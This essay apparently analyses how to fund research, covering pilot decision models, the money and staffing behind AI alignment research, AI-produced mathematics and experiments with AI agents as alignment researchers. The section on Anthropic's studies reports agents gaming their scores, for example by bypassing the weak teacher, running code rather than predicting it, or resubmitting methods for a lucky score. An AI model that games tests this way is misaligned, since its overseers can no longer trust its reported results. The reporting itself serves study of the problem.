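5. After a fail, the chance is 0.03 ÷ 0.59, or about 5%, so the funder stops.
6. The expected gain is 0.27 × 250 − 0.41 × 100 − 5 = 21.5.

The pilot turns an expected loss of 25 into an expected gain of 21.5, even though there is a 59% chance that it will fail and the funder will have only a negative result to show for the money. The gain comes from being able to stop, and it shrinks as the pilot becomes less informative:

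| Sound routes that pass | Unsound routes that pass | Chance the route is sound after a pass | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 40 |
| 90% | 20% | 66% | 21.5 |
| 80% | 30% | 53% | 10 |
| 70% | 40% | 43% | −1.5 |
| 60% | 50% | 34% | −5 |

The funder would do better to do nothing than to run either the 70/40 or the 60/50 pilot. A pass in the 70/40 pilot would still justify going ahead, but the information is worth less than the 5 it costs. With the 60/50 pilot, the funder would stop whatever the result and lose the 5.

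If the funder goes ahead after a pass, the expected gain is 45s − 70u − 5, where s is the share of sound routes that pass and u is the share of unsound ones that pass. Passing another tenth of the unsound routes lowers the gain by 7, while rejecting another tenth of the sound ones lowers it by 4.5. If the experts who assess the pilot like the route so much that they pass half of the unsound ones, the gain falls from 21.5 to 0.5.

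Weitzman and colleagues made the same argument about fuel from coal. After the oil embargo of 1973, many people in Washington wanted a crash programme to build a large industry. The economists thought the government should decide only whether the technology looked good enough to justify another step. They used a model from *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981), in which a funder learns more with each dollar spent and can stop at any time. For a $10 billion programme leading to an industry that made a million barrels a day, they calculated that the government should keep going as long as it expected the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil. Continuing could make sense even at that expected cost because the government would build the industry only if the fuel turned out to be much cheaper than expected. They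 also suspected that three or four chances to stop would be nearly as good as continuous review.

With the same costs, the 90/20 pilot helps only if the funder initially puts the chance that the route is sound between about 16% and 79%. At 80%, the ripeness of the vaccine programme in the p × e model, full commitment is worth 100 on average, and running the pilot first would reduce that to 99. At 5%, the figure for the battery programme, a pass would raise the chance only to 19%, so the funder should stop whether or not the pilot passes. A pilot is most useful to a funder who can't tell which of the two programmes a field resembles.

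Short pilots can also reject good research that starts slowly, such as the HHMI investigators' work. The funder needs an early sign that the route is sound. LIGO's detectors, for example, met a sensitivity target ten years before they found any gravitational waves. A chemist with a new theory of battery materials could look for a similar sign by predicting the properties of ten compounds that nobody has made, then making them to check the predictions.

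## What the funding of AI alignment research has shown so far

Alignment research is a young field, and its funders have changed their minds several times about what it lacks. Its researchers look for ways to train AI systems to reliably pursue what people intend, to test whether the training has worked, and to keep the systems under human control as they become more capable. AI companies pay for much of this work by employing their own researchers, though they rarely publish what they spend. Much of the rest of the money comes from philanthropy, above all from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Governments contribute smaller amounts. Most published totals cover AI safety as a whole, which also includes policy, computer security and the training of newcomers, so alignment research receives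 only part of them.

### From too few people to too little money

In 2017 donors gave about $9 million for AI safety, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient Giving funds. In Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that a lack of talent and of "strategic clarity" limited its early work on AI. The second is close to a lack of ideas, since it means nobody could say which research would help. Coefficient therefore paid for training and small research centres, and left them free to explore. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that became MATS, now one of the field's main training schemes. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now trains around 100 at a time, several times a year.

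FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a charitable fund in February 2022 and went bankrupt that November. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million went to Anthropic, an AI company, which left about $30 million for all the others. The larger loss was the money people had been counting on, which *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts at several hundred million dollars a year across all the causes that FTX's founders supported.

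The exchange's failure was a funding shock, because it had nothing to do with how promising alignment research was. It affected the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new groups, many of them in AI safety. According to the fund managers' report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022 the managers raised the rating a proposal needed. The new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. By July 2023 they had less than $1 million left, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the higher bar. The managers wanted to fund these projects, so money clearly limited this fund.

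John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who doubts that money can buy expertise, wrote in 2023 that the field had become short of money. For years, grantmakers (the people who assess proposals and recommend grants) had told him that they lacked good people and projects to support. This had reversed within a month or two, and one new funding round had drawn far more promising applications than it could pay for. Wentworth concluded that donors who had stayed away should now give, and that training more junior researchers made less sense for the moment. He based this on what he had heard in conversation, and did not know whether the shortage would last.

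The largest funder still had money. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research, estimated in *New roles on my team* (2023) that it had given about $25 million for such research in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought it could readily double that with more staff. At the time, she was almost the only person there working mainly on technical grants, and she had spent her first months helping researchers who had lost FTX money. An applicant who got no reply that year might have blamed a lack of money, but part of the problem was that too few people were reading applications.

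More grant reviewers might not have found many more projects worth funding, though. Before Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals, its grantmaker Peter Favaloro wrote that the organisation had too few staff, but had also looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

By early 2025 Coefficient Giving thought the main constraint had changed again. Better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, and it concluded that the field now lacked money and people more than "useful research paradigms". If that is right, an earlier shortage of ideas had eased, in large part because of work outside the field, where AI companies had built systems worth experimenting on. Fusion researchers also got their stronger magnets from advances outside their field. Coefficient's reasoning also means that the growth in funding after 2025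 was not a funding shock. Coefficient gave more because the research looked more promising, so any progress since then could be due to the better models as well as the money.

| Period | Money | What funders thought was short |
|---|---|---|
| About 2017 | $9 million from all donors | People, and a clear idea of what to do |
| 2022–23 | About $25 million a year in Open Philanthropy's technical grants | Money at smaller funds, staff at Open Philanthropy |
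| 2024 | $46 million in its technical grants | Staff, and excellent projects ready to fund |
| 2025 | $157 million in its technical grants | Money and people |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected from Coefficient for technical safety, security and training | Staff, founders and senior researchers |

The jump in the last row is smaller than it looks, because the 2026 figure covers more kinds of work. Counting the same kinds of work, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 2026 figure is still roughly triple the 2025 one.

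### The money expected from AI wealth

Other funders are growing too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the small-grants platform Manifund, lists 13 funders with their giving in 2025 and forecasts for 2026. These amounts total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders give to each other. The forecasts include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June.

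Much more funding may follow. Berger told Semafor that the shares of Anthropic and OpenAI could soon produce charitable spending of around $40 billion a year (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two companies' stock market listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and the $40 billion figure is based on donors spending 10% of those assets each year. Both listings were still only planned when Berger spoke, and donors may give more slowly than that or change their minds. The $40 billion also covers every cause, from malaria to farm animals. If a twentieth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about as much as the 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

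A forecast of how much donors will give also doesn't show how much researchers can use. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, writes in *About me and Manifund* that the world spent about 1,000 times as much on developing advanced AI in 2025 as on making it safe. That is a reason to want more safety research, but it doesn't show that a lack of money is what limits it. El Salvador had little investment too, and more savings would not have helped. Chen's worry is closer to the view that money comes in the wrong form. He thinks grants got the field this far but cannot handle billions of dollars a year.

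### What the applications show

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that it launched in 2025 with other governments, charities and companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 8% of the applications. The partners have raised £27 million for this round and later ones, so the average grant can't be more than £450,000.

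On its own, the 8% success rate is weak evidence that good ideas went unfunded. The institute rejected about seven in eight applicants at the first stage, where it checked criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. Anyone can send a short application to a well-publicised fund, and many of these applications may have had little to do with alignment. Of the shortlisted proposals, 59% won a grant. The 41 that didn't would be the most useful for a new funder to read, since they would show whether more money would have helped.

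A smaller competition offers clearer evidence. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, finished giving away $1 million. Manifund reports that it received 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 won grants averaging about $30,000. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from the round. Funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. Endorsements may have been easy to get, but the field could easily have afforded these projects. They lacked a funder set up to handle dozens of small grants, and some funders of that kind have since appeared. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made over 1,200 grants, nearly all of them in 2026, and takes between five and twelve days on average to decide on its two main types of grant.

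The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, expected to give $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63 million after seeing the applications. Moskovitz had joined the round and supplied $29 million of this, but Tallinn's share alone exceeded $28 million. The donors evidently found more they wanted to fund than they had planned for, although they may instead have had more money to give.

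Applications can also show whether outsiders are bringing new approaches. The Alignment Project's winners include mathematicians, cognitive scientists and a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who plan to apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. Funding these groups looks more like a search for missing ideas than an effort to scale up known methods. It is too early to know whether the newcomers will contribute something new or relabel work they would have done anyway as alignment research.

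### Plenty of beginners and too few people to lead them

Most newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which pair them with experienced researchers for a few months. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and MATS accepts 4% to 7%. These rates exaggerate how much talent goes unfunded, because one person can apply to several fellowships. If 1,000 people each applied to ten fellowships with 300 places in total, the fellowships would accept 3% of the 10,000 applications, but 30% of the people would get a place.

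The number of fellowship places is also large for such a young field. Fellowships expect to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for Manifund, extrapolated from older counts that about 1,400 people were working full-time on AI safety in spring 2026, although a grantmaker at Coefficient replied that this was probably too low. MATS reports that over 80% of its former fellows now work in the field. If the same were true of all fellowships, at least 1,600 newcomers would be looking for jobs that year. The real number is probably smaller, because some people complete several fellowships and other programmes may place fewer of their graduates.

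Some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that money isn't what limits their growth. The limit is more likely to be the number of experienced people who can supervise. Organisations say they have trouble hiring senior researchers and research managers, so they look for recruits who can work alone, which few beginners can. Coefficient Giving also competes for staff with AI companies where safety researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, and such high pay is one sign that a shortage of experienced people is the binding constraint.

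Money can increase the number of team leaders only slowly if they have to be trained from scratch, since that takes years. It can bring in senior people from other fields faster. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The decision took 12 days from the first conversation. Tsimerman's recruits will know a lot of mathematics but little about alignment, so the grant is a bet on new ideas as much as on additional researchers.

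### A call for founders

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find people to start new AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* calls top talent the bottleneck and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project offers between $200,000 and $2 million for developing a plan, and potentially $200 million or more for a large organisation with a strong team. Since Coefficient Giving pays people to find recipients for sums like these, it evidently has more trouble finding recipients than money.

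Coefficient has a list of organisations it would like to see, so it doesn't think it is short of ideas for what to build. But many of these are not research groups. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of its AI teams, gives the examples of a scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors. Someone can know that AI companies need auditors without knowing how to make a very capable AI system trustworthy.

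The guidance for founders also warns that they will enter a field where "experts disagree on fundamental assumptions", with few reliable signs of whether their work is succeeding. When experts can't agree on the next steps, the field often lacks ideas, and adding organisations won't settle the disagreement. But Coefficient also invites proposals that aren't on its list, which makes the call a cheap test of what is missing. Coefficient will learn that it needed organisers if experienced founders mostly propose items from the list, and that it was missing ideas too if good proposals come with approaches its staff had never considered.

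### Whether grantmakers are the limit

Muehlhauser thinks the binding constraint is instead a shortage of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he writes that donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years but have very few people to find and check projects. Hazell, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 such people in the world. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually go unspent for another year.

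The blogger Scott Alexander, who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, was not convinced. He named five established organisations he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why a funder with unspent money did not fund them. Muehlhauser replied that such groups may want to depend less on Coefficient, may be waiting for its staff to review them, or may be able to use more money well but not well enough to meet its standard. Only the wait for a review reflects a shortage of staff. If an organisation's extra work falls below the standard, Coefficient has judged the marginal return too low, and more grantmakers would help only if they found something better to fund.

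Abramovitch also objected that, with his estimate of 1,400 workers and about 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker has only 28 people to look after, many of whom work for companies or governments that need no grants. The Coefficient grantmaker who answered him said that this ratio leaves out the hardest part of the job, creating new organisations, which can take months of searching for a founder.

Coefficient Giving's spending suggests that staff time is a looser limit than Muehlhauser's post implies. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It did this partly by hiring, but also by shortening its investigations, requiring fewer approvals and making bigger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Staff time seems to limit the number of decisions a funder can make more than the amount it can spend, so a funder short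 of staff time will tend to favour large grants to groups it already knows. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also makes grants, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it responded to the same shortage by considering only researchers nominated by established experts. Both practices could exclude unknown people with new ideas.

More grantmakers would not necessarily recognise that person either. In 2023 Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on alignment, although he had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly straightforwardly (Bergal and colleagues). He relied on good references and her comments in other discussions. He also recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner, despite doubting his research directions, because Turner's earlier work had turned out to be more interesting than he expected. Both decisions seem reasonable,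 but a funder that judges people because it can't judge their research will struggle to know which ideas the field is missing.

Most of these diagnoses come from people with a stake in them. Muehlhauser's post and Cotra's were job advertisements, and the Long-Term Future Fund was asking for donations when it reported its shortage. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), which says the field has "a lack of good opportunities" for the money that is coming, is itself an appeal for funds to create them. They may all be right about their own part of the field, but an organisation that wants money spent on hiring will rarely report that nobody knows what the new staff should do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that alignment lacks basic ideas, is an exception, though it has its own approach to defend.

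### How to find out what the money does

No published study appears to have measured the causal effect of alignment funding. Funders rely mostly on success stories. Manifund, for example, gave $143,000 in 2023 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the grant had been an investment, its stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than all the money it had passed on through the same scheme. This shows that Manifund was skilled or lucky in choosing a group that other funders would later support, but not that Timaeus made AI systems safer or would have failed without the money.

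The FTX collapse makes a better comparison possible. When the Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, it began rejecting proposals whose ratings would have won a grant a few months earlier. The fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. If it made them at a steady pace, about 60 to 70 of the earlier ones went to proposals below the new bar. A researcher could compare what those grantees went on to do with what applicants with the same ratings did after being turned down in 2023.

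The comparison would need an adjustment, because ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed, and interest in AI safety then grew quickly. Somebody turned down in 2023 may have found a job that did not exist in 2022. Applicants rated highly enough to win a grant in either year would have faced the same change in the job market, so the researcher could subtract the difference between the 2022 and 2023 groups of these applicants. The result would be a rough estimate of a grant's effect, though some rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere, as they do at the NIH.

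Funders hold most of the data for this. Manifund's *Trace* compiles records of AI safety grants from public sources, which helps to follow the winners, but a study also needs the names and ratings of unsuccessful applicants. The Alignment Project could ask its 41 unsuccessful finalists each year, with their permission, what they are working on and who pays for it.

Future competitions could produce better evidence at almost no cost by choosing winners by lottery. If grantmaking.ai had drawn lots among its 91 endorsed projects, the 33 winners and 58 losers would have differed only by chance. With groups that small, a study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise of about 30 percentage points in the share of projects that produced something useful. To detect smaller effects, several funders could hold lotteries for proposals near their cut-offs and pool the results.

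Funders would still have to decide what counts as useful. Papers and jobs in the field are easy to count, but a stalled programme can produce both. Some kinds of alignment research can be tested more directly. A funder could have one team train a hidden fault into an AI model and see whether methods from funded projects find it more often than methods from projects that were turned down. For more theoretical work, experts could judge the results a few years later without knowing who had received a grant, although they would need to agree on what counts as progress.

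## Whether computing power can supply missing ideas

Until recently, a funder could only pursue a missing idea by paying people who might have it. If AI systems can find new ideas, a funder can buy ideas by paying for computing. A programme that lacks an idea would then be short of money, and there would be little point in telling the two shortages apart. In the p × e model, spending on computing might raise p, the ripeness of the known routes, as well as e.

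### Four thousand open problems

The best evidence so far comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an AI model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they contain results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. Nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent.

The model made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases at another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

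The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. If all 4,000 attempts, including the failures, cost as much as the average success, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 results. At $150 an hour, $10,800 would pay a researcher for less than two weeks.

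Some of these problems probably never lacked an idea. There are far more open problems than mathematicians with time to work on them. In May 2026 an earlier OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted by Marcus in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, explained that AI often succeeds by patiently following paths that a person might dismiss as a waste of time. If Bloom is right, p was already high for such problems and e was low, so enough paid mathematicians might have solved them too.

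Patience is a less convincing explanation for the famous problems. The same model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a $1 million prize since 2000. Leech and colleagues also count 90 results on the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as most important. Many able people had tried and failed to solve these problems, which is a common sign of a missing idea. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) says the 372 papers contain "clever new ideas", which mathematicians could use for many other things once they understood them. So for at least some problems, a machine seems to have found the missing idea in a few hours.

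The 3,600 or so failures are harder to interpret. If the model had the same 9.3% chance on every problem and each attempt was independent, ten attempts at each would solve 62% of them. But the model may be able to solve 9.3% of the problems every time and the rest never, so that nine more attempts would add nothing. The success rate from a single run fits both possibilities, and the truth is probably somewhere between them. OpenAI could find out cheaply by running the model again on a few hundred of the failures. Until someone does, it will be unclear whether the unsolved problems need more computing power or something that this model cannot supply.

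Better models seem to have mattered at least as much as more spending on computing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten long-open problems that an earlier internal model solved for roughly $2,000 in total. OpenAI began training the newer model on 28 August. By 21 September it had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The price of a few hours' computing does not include the cost of training such a model, which few philanthropic funders could afford. They could not rent this one either, because OpenAI had kept it private. The advisory group warned that private models could let AI companies get ahead of everyone else in mathematics.

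### What proof checkers do

Many of OpenAI's proofs come with a version in Lean, the proof-checking language. De Moura explains in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Lean rejects an incorrect proof immediately and that several independent programs can do the checking. Without such a tool, mathematicians rely largely on people they know and journals they trust, because nobody can personally verify every result they use. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". A model that produces 722 manuscripts at once makes the bottleneck much worse, unless computers do the checking.

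At the time of the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on that argument. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

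Lean cannot check whether the statement it has verified means the same as the original problem. A mathematician still has to compare the two, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

Automatic checking also makes mathematics unusually well suited to AI. A company can have a model attempt huge numbers of proofs, keep those that pass and train on them. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thinks OpenAI may have exploited this in a way that would not work on other subjects. He objects that its initial announcement gave too little detail for outsiders to judge. He also complains that nobody knew the failure rate, though OpenAI's count of about 4,000 attempted problems gives a good idea of it. Of these criticisms, his doubt about other subjects matters most for alignment research, where few results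 come with a proof.

### Resolution's plan for alignment theory

The largest philanthropic bet on carrying this success over to alignment is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new research organisation. Of this, $108 million is firm, including a small budget for grants to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient is the only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from others once it has shown that its approach works.

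Resolution calls its approach "semiautomated alignment theory", in which researchers and AI systems work together on the mathematics of alignment. It argues that the best AI systems can now make nontrivial theoretical progress. It also argues that theory offers more ways to check whether a result is true than experiments that try to raise a score, since a model can score higher without becoming safer. Resolution therefore plans to buy a great deal of AI reasoning, along with enough computing for small and medium-sized experiments. It thinks speed matters because AI companies have more resources and may build systems far more capable than people within a few years.

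Both steps are plausible, but the comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. OpenAI gave its model problems that someone had already stated, whereas much of the work in alignment theory is finding a statement worth proving. Suppose an AI system proves that a training method produces honest models whenever the training data meet two conditions. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows, but researchers would have to judge by argument and experiment whether real training data meet the conditions and whether the theorem's definition of honesty rules out the kinds of deception people worry about. A proof that rests on the wrong definition could give them false confidence.

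The conditions on the $52 million suggest that Coefficient and Resolution expect people and computing power to limit the work. Neither condition tests whether the approach is sound. Resolution could hire well, use all its computing power and still prove theorems that don't apply to real systems. But Resolution says it will also count evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result, and Coefficient could learn a lot from that evidence before making a larger grant.

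### Claude agents as alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested more directly whether AI systems can do alignment research. In April 2026 it reported an experiment on how a weak AI model can train a stronger one, which stands in for the problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

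score = (strong model after weak teaching − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model's best − weak teacher)

The strong model's best is its performance after training on correct answers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model's best is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared what they found. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

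The agents developed their methods on the task of judging which of two chat replies people would prefer. The researchers also tested methods on other tasks, where the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. The second one they tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products, it gained only half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that this trial was too simple to be conclusive, but also warns that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

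Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but ran them instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They had chosen a task with one objective score, which most alignment problems don't have.

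In an August follow-up on more practical problems, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small AI models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

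The best methods closed 82% of the gap to a perfect safety score for deception. Across all the behaviours, the figure ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a task. Chen and colleagues kept one test for each behaviour hidden from the agents, and the top method improved the model on all ten. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements did not carry over when the agents could work toward only one test.

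Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human method for all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test and revise roughly 150 methods while the people could not revise theirs at all. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the computing to train the models, while one person's eight hours would cost $1,200.

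In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human methods and 30 without them. The two sets did about equally well, so human ideas were not the scarce input for these problems. The agents mostly didn't need new ideas of their own either. They had read the published research, and 98% of their methods for the flattery problem followed one approach from it. In a single trial without that reading, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29% to 21%. In the p × e model, the agents mainly raised e, by testing variations on known methods far faster than people could.

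The agents could also produce less familiar methods. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any proposal that an AI judge considered too conventional. The winning methods were rated more novel than the human ones and did at least as well on the scores the agents were trying to raise. In the simulated conversations, the novel method reduced power-seeking much more than the usual one did, but reduced flattery less. A funder looking for a new approach could buy hundreds of unusual proposals this way, but would need a good test to choose which to keep.

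The August study also used a model closer to the ones people use than the April study did. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already had some of that training, and the score covers only the ten behaviours that Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

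### Institutions and the speed of research

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues against relying on AI systems to do most alignment research. It criticises the assumption that AI capability limits alignment research and that progress will therefore speed up just as the risks grow. Some forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold it back more than a lack of intelligence does.

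Anthropic's experiments give this view some support. Before the agents could do anything useful, people had to choose the tests, withhold some data from them and build a system to catch cheating. Someone with authority also has to decide whether to use a new method in a product. If such work takes years to organise, a funder who waits for better AI before paying for it may miss the critical months. But small teams set up both experiments, and $18,000 is very little for an alignment study. Institutions seem more likely to be the limit when a company has to change how it trains its main models, or when outsiders need access to a private model.

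AI companies' own figures give a mixed picture of how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, the cost of 16 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour.

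The time saved by an agent with a 46% success rate depends on how long it takes to spot the failures. Suppose a researcher gives every task to the agent first and then does the ones it fails. If checking took no time, the researcher would spend 54% as long as before. The table shows how this figure changes when checking takes longer.

| Time to check one attempt, compared with doing the task | Researcher's time at 23% success | Researcher's time at 46% success |
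|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 54% |
| A quarter | 102% | 79% |
| Half | 127% | 104% |

If checking takes a quarter as long as the task, agents that were useless in March save a fifth of the researcher's time by October. If checking takes half as long as the task, the agents still waste time in October. Real researchers would avoid some of this waste by not delegating the tasks that agents usually fail.

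In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

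The two companies measured different things, so both reports can be right. An agent may finish half the tasks it is given while the laboratory as a whole still waits for training runs, decisions and code review. Neither report gives separate figures for alignment research, and alignment researchers may have more trouble than engineers in telling whether an agent has succeeded.

### The cost of checking an idea

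Whether computing can replace missing ideas depends largely on how cheaply somebody can verify a proposed one. Let g be the cost of generating a proposal, v the cost of checking it and q the share of proposals that are sound. If the check never makes a mistake, then:

cost per sound idea = (g + v) ÷ q

Suppose each proposal costs $300 to generate and 9% of proposals are sound. If a computer can check each proposal for $10, finding a sound one costs about $3,400. If each proposal needs a $20,000 experiment, finding a sound one costs about $226,000. Making generation free would cut the total by 97% with computer checks but by only 1.5% with experiments. A funder who depends on such experiments should spend on cheaper tests before buying more proposals.

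Mistakes in checking do more damage when most proposals are unsound. If a test passes 90% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones, and 9% of proposals are sound, only 31% of those that pass will be sound. If 1% are sound, the figure falls to 4%. If a proof checker never passes an invalid proof, every proof it passes is valid, however many invalid ones the model produces.

Errors may also be less random than this calculation assumes, because agents that search for a high score will find the test's weaknesses as well as good methods. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research can be dangerous where success is hard to judge, because people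 may miss the agents' errors. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that already had public tests to avoid such questions.

Some of the most important alignment problems have no such test. A new kind of failure may appear only in more capable models, or only after an agent has worked for several days, so each attempt to study it is slow and expensive. Anthropic's researchers expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. This makes better tests an attractive use of a funder's computing budget, including research on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Designing a new test could still require an idea that nobody has had yet. Agents can propose tests too, but somebody has to know whether a model that passes one is safe.

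## Which alignment agendas are short of money and which of ideas

Alignment researchers follow different research agendas, each of which is one group's plan for solving part of the problem, with its own assumptions and methods. More money could help one agenda a great deal and do almost nothing for another, so a funder needs to diagnose each one separately. Four of the best-known agendas are agent foundations, eliciting latent knowledge, mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight.

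### Agent foundations

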